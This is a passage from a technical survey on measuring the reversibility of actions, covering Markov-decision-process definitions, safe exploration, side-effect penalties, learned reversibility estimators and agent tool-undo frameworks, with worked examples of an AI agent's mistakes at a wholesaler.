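Reinforcement learning uses Markov decision processes, which do have probabilities. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the *degree of reversibility* of an action *a* in a state *s* as

φ(*s*, *a*) = sup over all policies π of the probability, under π, of visiting *s* again after taking *a* in *s*.

"Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that none of the probabilities exceeds, so φ is in effect the best chance of return under any policy. A second version, φ_K, counts only returns within *K* steps, with the action itself as the first step. Grinsztajn and colleagues call an action reversible if φ = 1 and irreversible if φ = 0, but don't name the cases in between.

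In a deterministic world φ can only be 0 or 1, because every action has a single outcome. It is 1 if some sequence of actions leads back to *s*, since an agent can follow that sequence and return with certainty, and 0 otherwise.

Restoring the old version of the wholesaler's price list works 95% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The overwriting itself takes one of the *K* steps, leaving *K* − 1 attempts to restore the list, so φ_K = 1 − 0.05^(K−1). This approaches 1 as *K* grows, so φ = 1 and the overwriting counts as reversible, although no fixed number of steps guarantees that the old version will be restored.

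The degree falls between 0 and 1 when a failed attempt can do lasting damage. Suppose each attempt to restore the file succeeds with probability 0.90, does nothing with probability 0.08 and destroys the version history with probability 0.02. If the clerk keeps trying until the file is restored or the history is destroyed, the chance *x* of eventual success satisfies *x* = 0.90 + 0.08*x*, which gives *x* = 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978. The best method can also depend on how much time is available. Suppose the clerk could instead use a data-recovery firm, which gets one attempt, succeeds with probability 0.97 and otherwise destroys the history. With time for only one attempt, the clerk should use the firm, so φ₂ = 0.97. With unlimited time, retrying the software is slightly better, so φ ≈ 0.978.

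With probabilities, one can also compare the earlier definitions on a single scale. In a model with finitely many states, an action is strongly reversible exactly when φ = 1, assuming that every listed outcome has a fixed, positive probability. Weak reversibility implies that φ is above 0, but an action can have φ above 0 without being weakly reversible. If the window breaks one time in a thousand and is otherwise easy to reopen, closing it has φ = 0.999 but is irreversible under Med and colleagues' definition. The number is more useful for deciding whether to close a window, though a designer might well prefer the stricter label if the rare outcome were a death.

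Grinsztajn and colleagues also define the degree of reversibility for one fixed policy, φ_π, as the probability that an agent following that policy returns to the earlier state. If the wholesaler's agent never tries to restore files, φ_π is zero when it overwrites one, even if someone else could easily undo the change. The exact degree is generally hard to compute, so they estimate reversibility from an agent's experience.

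### Exploring without getting stuck

An agent that is still learning has the further difficulty that it doesn't know what its actions do. Many learning algorithms are guaranteed to explore efficiently, but usually only if the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe such an environment as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They object that few physical systems are ergodic. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, can't get itself back into the air.

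Ergodicity is closely related to the reversibility of single actions. Daum and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic problem, an agent can always get back to its starting state if and only if every action is undoable in every state the agent can reach. If the agent can always get back to the start, it can undo any action by going there and repeating the steps that led up to the action. Conversely, if it can undo every action, it can get back to the start by undoing its actions in reverse order.

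Requiring a guaranteed return would rule out almost every exploration policy in practice, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of an accident. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the user choose a probability δ. The agent leaves a home state *s*₀ and follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time *T*, perhaps because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a single return policy that brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about how the environment works.

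This definition differs from the degree of reversibility in that it applies to a whole course of exploration rather than one action, concerns a return to home rather than to the previous state, and uses a probability that covers the agent's ignorance as well as chance events. Moldovan and Abbeel defend the definition by showing how simpler ones fail.

A list of permitted states and actions can't guarantee safety, because an action can't always be labelled safe or unsafe on its own. In their counterexample, an agent starts in state *S* and takes action *a*. One policy continues with a mixture of *a* and *b* and is safe at the 0.8 level. Another takes *a* once and then repeats *c* for ever, which is certain to end in a state with no exit. Both policies begin with *a* in *S*, so whether that action is safe depends on how often the agent takes the risks that follow. If each *c* carried a one-in-ten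 risk of reaching the state with no exit, an agent would have a 90% chance of avoiding it after one *c* but only about a 35% chance after ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Similarly, a tool on an AI agent's fixed list of permitted tools may be safe to use once but not repeatedly.

A weaker proposal requires only that a way back probably exists, even if the agent doesn't know which way it is. Suppose an agent can go from *S* to *B* and believes that one of two worlds is real, each with probability 0.5. The way back from *B* is through *U* in one world and through *L* in the other, and the wrong choice is a dead end. The agent can be certain before it leaves that a way back exists, but any return policy succeeds with probability at most 0.5, so going to *B* isn't δ-safe for any higher δ. With a signpost at *B*, the single policy "follow the signpost" would return the agent in both worlds.

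The mistake in that proposal is the order of "for every" and "there is", which also matters for uniform reversibility. Every world has a return policy, but no single policy works in all of them. The thermostat example has the same structure, with two possible pasts instead of two possible worlds.

Averaging over the possible worlds before planning doesn't work either. Suppose a door is either locked or unlocked, with equal probability. If the first push fails, so will all the others. But an agent that averages the two worlds would model each push as having a separate 50% chance of opening the door, and would conclude that enough pushes are bound to succeed. Similarly, φ = 1 for the price list depends on each attempt having an independent 95% chance of success. If the software instead always works on the same 95% of files and never on the other 5%, a case the fairness assumption excludes,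 retrying achieves nothing and the chance of restoring a given file stays at 0.95.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no algorithm that answers quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is quick to check. It guarantees safety but excludes some safe policies. In one of their tests on simulated terrain, moving east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. Their method estimated the risk of failure at 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the agent moved east only if δ was 0.6 or lower. With δ set to 0.7, the agent would have rejected the move even though it met the requirement.

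### Reversible Markov chains

Probability theorists use "reversible" in an unrelated sense. A *Markov chain* moves between states at random, with nobody choosing actions. As Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a chain is reversible if, for every pair of states *s* and *t*,

P(*s*) P(*t* | *s*) = P(*t*) P(*s* | *t*),

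where P(*s*) is the long-run probability of being in *s* and P(*t* | *s*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *t*. This condition, called *detailed balance*, means that the chain moves from *s* to *t* as often as from *t* to *s*. A film of it would look statistically the same when played backwards.

A chain can return to every state without being reversible in this sense. Suppose a machine cycles through settings A, B and C, moving forwards with probability 0.9 and backwards with probability 0.1. It is certain to return to each setting, but a viewer could easily tell whether a film of it was running forwards or backwards. Detailed balance fails because ⅓ × 0.9 does not equal ⅓ × 0.1. Detailed balance can also hold where no return is possible. If a vase has a small chance of breaking each day and nobody mends it, its long-run probability of being broken is 1. Both sides of the equation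 for "intact" and "broken" are then zero, so detailed balance holds even though the vase never becomes intact again.

Barkley and colleagues use a related symmetry from physics to get more training data from each experience. If a simulated lunar lander slows down as it descends, the laws of motion also allow it to speed up as it ascends through the same positions, so the learning algorithm can train on both. This halved the number of steps needed in a task where a cart swings up a pole without friction. The mirrored lander reaches its earlier height with its velocity reversed, so it has not returned to its earlier state.

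## Reversal cost, time and probability as matters of degree

An action can be reversible even when reversing it would take too long or cost too much to be useful. If a forester fells an oak wood, someone can replant it, but it may take 150 years to look as it did. If a builder seals a $200 sensor into a concrete floor, someone can remove it, but for $9,000. A yes-or-no definition counts both actions as reversible, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take them.

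Climate scientists account for slow recovery by specifying a timescale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest" (*Annex I* glossary, 2023). Its previous definition, which Buhr and colleagues reproduce, instead compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state.

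The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a spill poisons a lake in a day and the lake clears in thirty years. Under the older definition, the damage is irreversible because thirty years is far longer than a day. Under the newer one, it is irreversible for a fishing business that plans five years ahead, but not for a water authority that plans two centuries ahead.

Both definitions count only natural recovery. If engineers could clean the lake within a year for $40 million, the damage would still count as irreversible on a five-year timescale. Buhr and colleagues, however, cite environmental research in which calling a change irreversible can amount to deciding that it is "too costly to reverse".

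### Weak and strong budgets

Canonaco and colleagues add costs to the planning definitions of reversibility. They call an action *k-bounded* reversible if reversing it costs at most *k*. They measure that cost in two ways because both the action and the steps of its reversal may have several possible outcomes.

- The *weak budget* assumes good luck during the reversal. For each possible outcome of the action, one finds the cheapest route back that could succeed. The budget is the cost of the most expensive of these routes.
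- The *strong budget* assumes bad luck. One considers only policies that guarantee a return and works out the most that each could cost. The budget is the lowest of these worst-case costs.

In their shopping example, an agent searches for an item, adds it to the cart and places an order. Every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Reversing the order means getting back to the state in which the item is in the cart. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel the order, search again and add the item again, which costs 3. After the item ships, the agent has to return it, search again and add it again, which costs 12. Placing the order can lead to either situation, so its weak budget is 12.

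The strong budget is unbounded because the item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, and the agent then has to search again. Under the fairness assumption, the agent eventually succeeds, but there is no limit on how many times it can fail first. By contrast, adding the item in the first place has a strong budget of 1, because the agent can remove the item if the step worked or search again if it failed.

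The unbounded cost also depends on requiring the agent to restore exactly the same state. Most people who cancel an order want their money back and don't care whether the item is in the cart. If it's enough to have no outstanding order, the agent only has to cancel or return the item, and the strong budget falls to 10.

Canonaco and colleagues do not calculate an average cost, because their models contain no probabilities. To extend their example, suppose each attempt to add the item again succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each round of searching and adding costs 2, and the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 rounds on average, so this part costs 2.5 on average. Reversal then costs an average of 3.5 before shipping and 12.5 after. The cost after shipping exceeds 16 only if the first three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%.

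If attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, reversal after shipping would cost 30 on average. The weak budget would still be 12 and the strong budget still unbounded, so both budgets are the same for a shop with reliable stock as for one that is nearly always sold out. A rule that lets agents act alone only when the strong budget is small would require human approval in both shops. That seems too cautious for the shop with reliable stock, at least for cheap goods.

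Canonaco and colleagues also computed budgets for 1,871 actions from the 20 planning domains that Med and colleagues had tested. They certified 900 actions as at least weakly reversible, using a single policy that works from every state. Of these, 383 had a finite strong budget, which was never above 2 when every step cost 1. For another 506, they found a policy that guarantees a return but has no upper limit on cost. All but two of the 506 came from Zenotravel, an air travel domain, where Med and colleagues had classed the same actions as strongly reversible. Both results can be correct, since a guaranteed return may still have unlimited cost.

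The tests certified 158 actions, or 8%, as irreversible and left 813 unclassified. (Med and colleagues' figure of 33% gives every domain equal weight.) The budgets are upper limits because the method searches only for reversals that involve the variables in the action's preconditions. A reversal outside that search may need a smaller budget, and some of the 506 actions may have a bounded reversal.

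The number of actions that count as reversible depends heavily on the budget. Among the 1,178 actions that suited the method, at least 788 had an outcome that no single step could reverse, but only 64 definitely had an outcome that ten steps could not reverse. When Canonaco and colleagues gave more weight to steps that involve more variables, the average weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2, although every action stayed in the same class.

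### Combining time and probability

Krakovna and colleagues combine time and probability in a single number. They define the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* as

R(*x*; *y*) = max over all policies π of E[γ^N],

where E means the average, *N* is the number of steps π takes to reach *y*, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. If the agent never arrives, γ^N counts as zero. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching *y*, which is the degree of reversibility measured from the state that the action produced. With a smaller γ, every extra step lowers the score.

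If γ = 0.99, a guaranteed return in three steps scores 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, while a guaranteed return in 300 steps scores about 0.05. If γ = 0.999, the longer return scores 0.74. Choosing γ therefore has much the same effect as choosing the IPCC's timescale, but γ is harder to interpret.

Very different prospects can have the same score. With γ = 0.99, a return that is certain but takes seventy steps scores 0.495, and so does a one-step attempt that works half the time and otherwise makes return impossible. The difference would matter to a hospital that had lost its patient records.

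One way to penalise side effects is to compare the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline), which Krakovna and colleagues call *unreachability*. Breaking a single vase raises it to its maximum of 1. So does pushing a box in one of their puzzles, either into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or to the side, where the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of the box.

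Their alternative is *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of reachability over every state *s* in the set of states *S*:

d(current; baseline) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it aside, so it now receives a larger penalty.

Relative reachability also gives an agent that has broken one vase some reason to spare the others, but that reason quickly weakens. Suppose a room contains ten vases, the state records only which ones are broken, and γ = 1. From the intact room, the agent can reach all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Breaking one vase halves that number, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. Breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001, although that vase may be worth as much as the first.

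### The diameter of an environment

Another measure uses the average time a journey takes. The *diameter* of a Markov decision process is the average travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, assuming the agent uses the fastest policy. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits it to Jaksch and colleagues (2010). *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

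D = max over *s* ≠ *s′* of min over π of E[steps from *s* to *s′*].

The diameter is finite exactly when the environment is ergodic, with a way from every state to every other.

In the price-list example, restoring the old file works 95% of the time, so getting from *Wrong* to *Right* takes 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 steps on average. If the model leaves out the customers, this is the longest journey, so the diameter is 1.05. Adding the state *Sent* makes the diameter infinite, because no action leads out of *Sent*.

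A finite diameter D guarantees that an agent can reverse any action in at most D further steps on average. But the diameter describes the whole environment, so it may be a poor guide to how easily a particular action can be reversed. A single irreversible action makes it infinite, however trivial that action is. A finite diameter may also be large because one state takes many steps to reach from another, even if no agent needs to go between them.

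Average travel time and discounted reachability also treat small risks very differently. If a return takes one step 99% of the time and otherwise never happens, the average travel time is infinite, but the discounted reachability with γ = 0.99 is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

### Selling at a loss

Economists usually use money to measure how hard an investment is to reverse. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) use *costly reversibility* to mean that a firm can resell equipment only for less than its purchase price. The firm can reverse the purchase at no cost if the two prices are equal, and the purchase is completely irreversible if the resale price is zero. Baley and Blanco (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, still model irreversibility as a gap between these prices.

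Abel and Eberly show that the gap between purchase and resale prices creates a range in which a firm should neither buy nor sell equipment. It should buy when an extra unit would bring in more than an upper threshold, and sell when its last unit brings in less than a lower one. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 new, resells for $38,000 and would be worth $60,000 to a firm in future earnings. A firm that already owns the machine should keep it, but an otherwise identical firm without one shouldn't buy it.

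These prices come from *Displaced Capital*, in which Ramey and Shapiro (2001) tracked the sale of equipment from three Californian aerospace plants that shut down after the Cold War. Items whose original price was known, all from one plant, sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for age. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that a firm that bought a $100,000 machine tool and resold it at once would get $38,000. At the same purchase price, a forklift would bring about $59,000 and a profiler, a huge machine for cutting aircraft parts, only $17,000.

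More specialised equipment lost more of its value because buyers in other industries had no use for its special features. One company bought a wind tunnel that could produce 270-mile-per-hour winds and rented it out, but most of its customers, such as bicycle helmet designers, needed only low speeds.

The figures come from a period when the aerospace industry was in steep decline and other aerospace firms had little reason to buy. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, another economist ran a similar analysis of used airliners sold while air travel was growing, and found no significant discount. The cost of reversing a purchase therefore depends on market conditions when the firm sells, which it may not be able to predict when it buys.

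Sellers could also get a better price by taking longer. The plant with the detailed records sold some of its equipment privately over four months and auctioned the rest in about a week. The equipment sold privately fetched about 55% more than similar equipment at the auction. Part of this premium came from a larger share of private buyers being aerospace firms, which paid more. After adjusting for this, the premium was about 25%, though this estimate is imprecise.

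The effective altruism article *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) defines the reversibility of a decision to move from state A to state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A. If returning costs $50, the decision's reversibility is 1/50. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

The direct cost of a reversal excludes the benefits lost by leaving the current state. For a developed national park, it includes demolishing the buildings and replanting the trees, but not the tax revenue from businesses that have to leave. This makes the score easy to estimate, but time counts only if it adds to the direct cost. Replanting a sequoia grove might be fairly cheap, so the decision to fell it would score well even though the new trees would take centuries to grow as large as the old ones. The score also doesn't reflect how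 much is at stake. A $1,000 reversal fee would make most people give up on a $900 purchase but would hardly matter for a $1 million one.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose the wholesaler's AI agent might make one of three mistakes, each committing $18,000. The figures are invented, and the wholesaler pays for any attempt at reversal, whether or not it works.

| Mistake | Cost of reversal | Time needed | Chance of success |
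|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an equipment lease | $4,000 | 1 day | 95% |
| Paying an unapproved invoice | $50 | 30 days | 90% |
| Buying returnable stock | $1,000 | 10 days | 100% |

The invoice mistake costs the least to reverse, the lease mistake takes the least time, and the stock mistake is the most certain to be reversed. Which one counts as the most reversible depends on how much weight cost, time and probability each get.

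- The reciprocal of the cost favours the invoice.
- Discounted reachability, with one step per day and γ = 0.99, favours the lease. The lease scores 0.94, the stock 0.90 and the invoice 0.67.
- The expected loss, which is the reversal cost plus the chance of failure times $18,000, favours the stock. The loss is $1,000 for the stock, $1,850 for the invoice and $4,900 for the lease.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these rankings. With γ = 0.999, discounted reachability favours the stock. If each mistake involved $5,000 instead of $18,000, the invoice would have the lowest expected loss, at $550, even though reversing it would be no easier.

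A single score may also leave out what the manager most needs to know. If the wholesaler needs the $18,000 to pay its staff in a week, only reversing the lease could bring the money back in time. The column of times shows this, but the expected loss of $4,900 makes the lease look like the worst of the three.

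## What learned estimates of reversibility measure

So far we have assumed that the costs and probabilities of reversal are known, but a learning agent usually has only a record of what happened when it acted. The degree of reversibility is the highest chance of return that any policy can achieve, and the agent can't tell from its record what the best policy would have achieved. Methods that learn from experience therefore estimate something narrower, such as how often the agent went back, or how often one way of going back worked.

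### Putting events in order

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate the degree of reversibility, a measure they defined, through *precedence*, meaning which of two states tends to come first. Ferret (2021), one of the group, explains the idea in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* with a glass and a rubber ball. When someone drops a glass from a table, the intact glass always comes before the broken one. A dropped ball bounces back up, so it is up about as often after being down as before. A consistent order therefore suggests that a change is irreversible.

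The method has four steps:

1. Record the agent's observations as it acts.
2. Pick pairs of observations that are at most a set number of steps apart, and shuffle each pair.
3. Train a neural network to output the probability that a pair is in the right order, using the recorded times as the answers.
4. Treat a change from *x* to *x′* as irreversible if the network is confident enough that *x* comes first.

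A network can learn to estimate reversibility without anyone labelling actions as reversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a learned score that rises each time an agent breaks a vase and stays level while the agent moves about. That score was learned from the behaviour of a random agent, which, Grinsztajn and colleagues object, may never reach the interesting parts of a task. Their later network uses a similar signal but can learn alongside the agent.

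To state their theorem, take the recorded runs of an agent that follows a policy π, and pick at random two moments, one when it is in *s* and one when it is in *s′*. Let ψ_π(*s′*, *s*) be the probability that *s* is the later of the two. The *empirical reversibility* of an action *a* in *s* is the average of ψ_π(*s′*, *s*) over the states *s′* that *a* can lead to. The theorem is that

empirical reversibility of *a* in *s* ≥ φ_π(*s*, *a*) / 2,

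where φ_π is the probability that an agent following π returns to *s*. The 2 is there because an agent that moves between two states for ever is in each one after the other half the time. The score is then 0.5, although return is certain.

A low score limits the chance of return. If an action scores 0.03, the agent has at most a 6% chance of getting back. But a high score doesn't guarantee a good chance of return. Suppose a rover starts nearly every run at the foot of a slope, reaches the top in 1% of runs and hardly ever slides back down. In the runs that include both places, the foot nearly always comes first, so sliding down scores close to 1 even though the rover has only a 1% chance of climbing back.

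The ceiling also applies only to the policy that produced the records. Grinsztajn and colleagues extend it to other policies by assuming that the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state. A score below ρ^*K*/2 then shows that no policy is certain to return within *K* steps. With four equally likely moves, this cutoff is 1/128 for three steps and about one in two million for ten. Their main experiments used cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.4, so the method could label an action irreversible without proof.

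### Cartpole and Sokoban

An agent can receive a penalty for moves that seem irreversible according to these scores, or a filter can reject such moves and make the agent choose again. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried both on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. With the penalty and no other reward, an agent learned to balance the pole for the full 200 steps.

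For a version of the pole-balancing task lasting up to 50,000 steps, the researchers trained the network on random play, in which the pole fell after 20 steps on average. When they then applied the filter with a cutoff of 0.4 to an agent that moved at random, the agent kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

This result doesn't show that the rejected moves were irreversible. A skilled controller could probably right the pole from many positions where random play drops it. The filter worked because, in this task, it helps to avoid moves that random play rarely recovers from.

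Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions are irreversible, and that some reversible ones are hard to recognise. Reversing one push against a wall, for example, takes 17 actions. An agent choosing among four moves at random would make a particular sequence of 17 about once in 17 billion attempts. The network's estimates were still highly accurate, presumably because it generalised from easier cases. An agent with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 test levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require an irreversible move, so the penalty didn't stop the agent from making one when it had to.

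The results depend heavily on the cutoff. In a test where wind blew an agent acting at random towards a cliff with probability 0.1 at each step, the agent survived for 29 of 250 steps on average without the filter. It survived for 56 steps with a cutoff of 0.1 and 249 with a cutoff of 0.4. In another test, the agent couldn't reach its goal if the cutoff was above 0.4.

### Learning to go back

A robot in training usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. To reduce this work, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do the task and another to restore the starting position. Before each action, the agent estimates how much reward the reset policy would earn afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is the predicted probability that the reset will succeed. When it is too low, the agent skips the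 action and the reset policy takes over.

In a simulated puck-pushing task, this method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%.

The estimate measures how well one policy can return to the start. As that policy improves, more actions count as safe, even though the environment hasn't changed. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their agent requests a manual reset after a fixed number of failed attempts, but those failures don't show that every other policy would have failed too. Even if a reset policy fails 300 times in a row, which suggests a success rate below 1%, a different policy might succeed on its first attempt.

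In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the program waits up to *K* steps after each action to see whether the agent returns to the earlier state, and records a 1 if it does and a 0 if it doesn't. A table holds a moving average of these results for each action in each state, which estimates how often the agent has recently returned within *K* steps. If *K* is 2, an action that takes ten steps to undo scores zero, however reliably the agent undoes it.

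They combined the table with a "rollback", in which the program returns the agent to its previous state whenever a move looks much worse than expected. In a grid world with a cliff, falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. But when they tested the parts separately, rollback alone scored −174.9, slightly better than the full system's −179.8. The table alone scored −427.5, worse than ordinary learning at −399.8. The improvement came from the simulator's ability to undo any move, and learning which moves were reversible contributed nothing. A real robot that has driven off a cliff can't be returned to its previous state this way.

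### Relying on people's knowledge

A person may know of a way back that the agent has never used. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, PAINT, that uses such knowledge. A supervisor labels some of the states the agent has visited as reversible if the agent could get back from them to where it started, and as irreversible otherwise. These labels train a classifier, and the agent asks for help when the estimated probability that its current state is reversible falls below 0.5.

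The supervisor doesn't have to label every state, because once an agent is stuck, every later state is irreversible too, until someone intervenes. The supervisor can find the moment the agent got stuck by checking the middle of the record, then the middle of the half that must contain that moment, and so on. A record of 1,000 states needs about ten labels. In a maze test, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. In two tests with a simulated robot arm, the agent needed 80 and 124 interventions, far fewer than with Leave No Trace or with precedence scores.

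In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places from which the agent could have returned. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because those places had nothing to do with the task, but it is an error if the aim is to find out which places the agent can return from.

Designers can also record in advance how to undo an action, as with Waghmare and Sufi's declared reversibility classes for tools. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) do this in *POLAR* for AI agents that call software tools. They write an *ontology*, here a structured list of which tools undo or compensate for others, how much is lost in doing so, and which tools have effects that nobody can undo. Before an agent makes a change, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of calls that would undo it. Each step has a score between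 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the steps score 0.99 and 0.75, the sequence scores 0.75, which is below the cutoff of 0.80, so POLAR blocks the change.

Six language models did simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with and without POLAR. POLAR raised average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four models that did worst without POLAR gained between 0.11 and 0.18 with it, but the rewards of the two strongest fell. In retail, one model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213, perhaps because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

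A further test casts doubt on whether POLAR's gains came from searching for ways to undo actions. The airline ontology contains no exact inverses, because even rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. A version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses therefore blocked nearly every change. With one model, it still gained 0.087 on airline tasks, about as much as the full version, which gained 0.080.

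POLAR's score measures whether someone has written down an acceptable undo. Of the 1,745 calls POLAR blocked, 52% had no candidate undo in the ontology, which could mean that none exists or that the ontology's writers left one out. Kang and colleagues never ran the undo sequences, so an approved call might still be impossible to undo.

### An undo nobody has tried

Suppose the wholesaler's AI agent archives discontinued products. The software has a "restore" command that always works, so archiving has a degree of reversibility of 1. The agent archives a product in each of 200 runs and restores it at most once per run. The table shows what two of the methods would estimate from the records, counting each change of state once.

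| Runs in which the agent restores the product | Observed rate of return | Precedence score | Degree of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, "active" comes before "archived" 200 times and after it 100 times, so the precedence score is 100/300. Both estimates rise down the table because the agent's habits change, while the software stays the same.

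If the agent had permanently deleted 200 products instead, the records would have the same pattern as in the first row, so no method that uses only the order of events could tell the two commands apart. Grinsztajn and colleagues recognise that a network may mistake an agent's habits for facts about the environment, and they reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour keeps changing and is partly random. This helps if the undo takes one or two steps, but random behaviour is unlikely to produce a long sequence of undo steps.

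In a simulator, researchers can search directly for a way back. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, save a simulated state, run recovery routines designed for the task, and label the state irreversible if every routine fails. They describe the result as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels would overstate irreversibility if the routines missed a way back.

Learned estimates could be compared with these labels. In one test, a simulated robot had to pass a trap whose pull was too strong to escape. When the trap was fairly large, the robot ended up in it in 88% of runs with a learned filter and in none with a filter that used the simulator's labels, but it didn't reach the goal with either. In another test, a cube slid towards the edge of a table. The learned estimate predicted falls very accurately, but at a high difficulty setting the cube fell in 95% of runs with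 either filter or no filter, because the robot's arm couldn't get in front of it.

Another approach combines pieces of experience into routes that no one has tried. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, learn a distance between states that is never longer than the distance by way of a third state. If one record shows a product going from "archived" to "draft", and another shows a product going from "draft" to "active", the method can infer a way from "archived" to "active". Myers and colleagues prove that it finds the best distances if the records cover every state and action, which they don't if nobody has ever used "restore".

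## Undoing consequences after the state has been restored

The measures described so far score how likely it is that a system can be restored to an earlier state, or how much time or resources that takes. But a system can return to exactly that state and still leave people worse off than if nobody had acted. How much worse depends partly on how long the restoration took and what happened in the meantime.

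### The earlier state and the counterfactual present

Suppose that on 2 March an AI agent deletes a shop's list of 5,000 newsletter subscribers, and the sign-up form stops working. In a normal week, 40 people join the list and 10 leave. The shop has a backup from that morning, and if an employee restores it the same afternoon, the list is almost what it would have been without the deletion. If nobody notices until 30 March, the backup still brings back all 5,000 names, but by then the list would have gained about 160 subscribers and lost about 40, leaving about 5,120. If the shop doesn't restore the backup until 31 August, the list will be wrong about some 1,300 people, including 260 who would have unsubscribed and will now get the newsletter again.

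The backup restores the earlier state as well in August as in March, but it doesn't restore the *counterfactual present*, the state that would exist now if the action had never happened. The gap between the two states usually widens with time, because the world would have kept changing. Nobody can back up the counterfactual present, since it never existed. The shop can estimate from past growth how many subscribers it is missing, but it can't find out who they are.

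In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, courts generally aim to award damages that put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong, as far as money can. Suppose a careless driver crashes a van into a café, which then closes for six weeks. Repairing the wall returns the building to its earlier state, but the café can also claim the profit it would have made during those weeks.

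Restoring the original state sometimes leaves a victim better off than they would have been if the wrong had never happened. If someone wrongly takes a van from a depot on Monday, the depot burns down on Tuesday and the van comes back on Wednesday, its owner has a van that would otherwise have burned.

### When the state and the consequences come apart

Restoring a state and undoing consequences can each succeed or fail without the other.

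| | Consequences undone | Consequences not undone |
|---|---|---|
| **State restored** | An agent changes a price in an online shop at 3 a.m. and changes it back before anyone visits the page. | A company deletes a public post about an employee's illness after 4,000 people have read it. |
| **State not restored** | An employer underpays a worker by $200 and pays the rest within the hour. | An agent deletes the only copy of a grant application on the day of the deadline. |

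The example of the underpaid worker comes from Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981), a paper on how databases handle changes that belong together. Gray notes that accountants correct an error by annotating it and adding a compensating entry, and never alter the books. The payroll records then show two payments instead of one, so they never return to their state before the mistake, but the worker has the right amount of money.

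Deleting the post restored the website to its earlier state, but 4,000 people still know about the illness. A backup can't help because it lets an owner replace lost or altered information, whereas disclosure leaves the original intact and creates extra copies, in people's heads and on their phones, that the owner can't reach.

Sometimes the owner can make the disclosed information useless, though not when it is a diagnosis. If the post had contained a password, the company could change it, and readers would know only the old one. That undoes most of the harm without undoing the disclosure, provided nobody has already used the password.

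The post counts as "state restored" only because the description leaves out what people have read, just as one version of the price-list model leaves out the customers. But a company can restore only what its own systems hold, so it is natural to describe only those systems. Database designers faced the same problem decades ago, when their systems began to control things such as cash machines.

### Compensating transactions and sagas

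A database *transaction* is a group of changes that must happen completely or not at all. For example, a bank transfer takes $100 from one account and adds it to another. If both changes succeed, the transaction *commits* and they become permanent. If something goes wrong first, the transaction *aborts*, and the system uses a log of the old values to undo any changes already made. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could undo his journey in by following the string back, but this did not revive the Minotaur he had killed.

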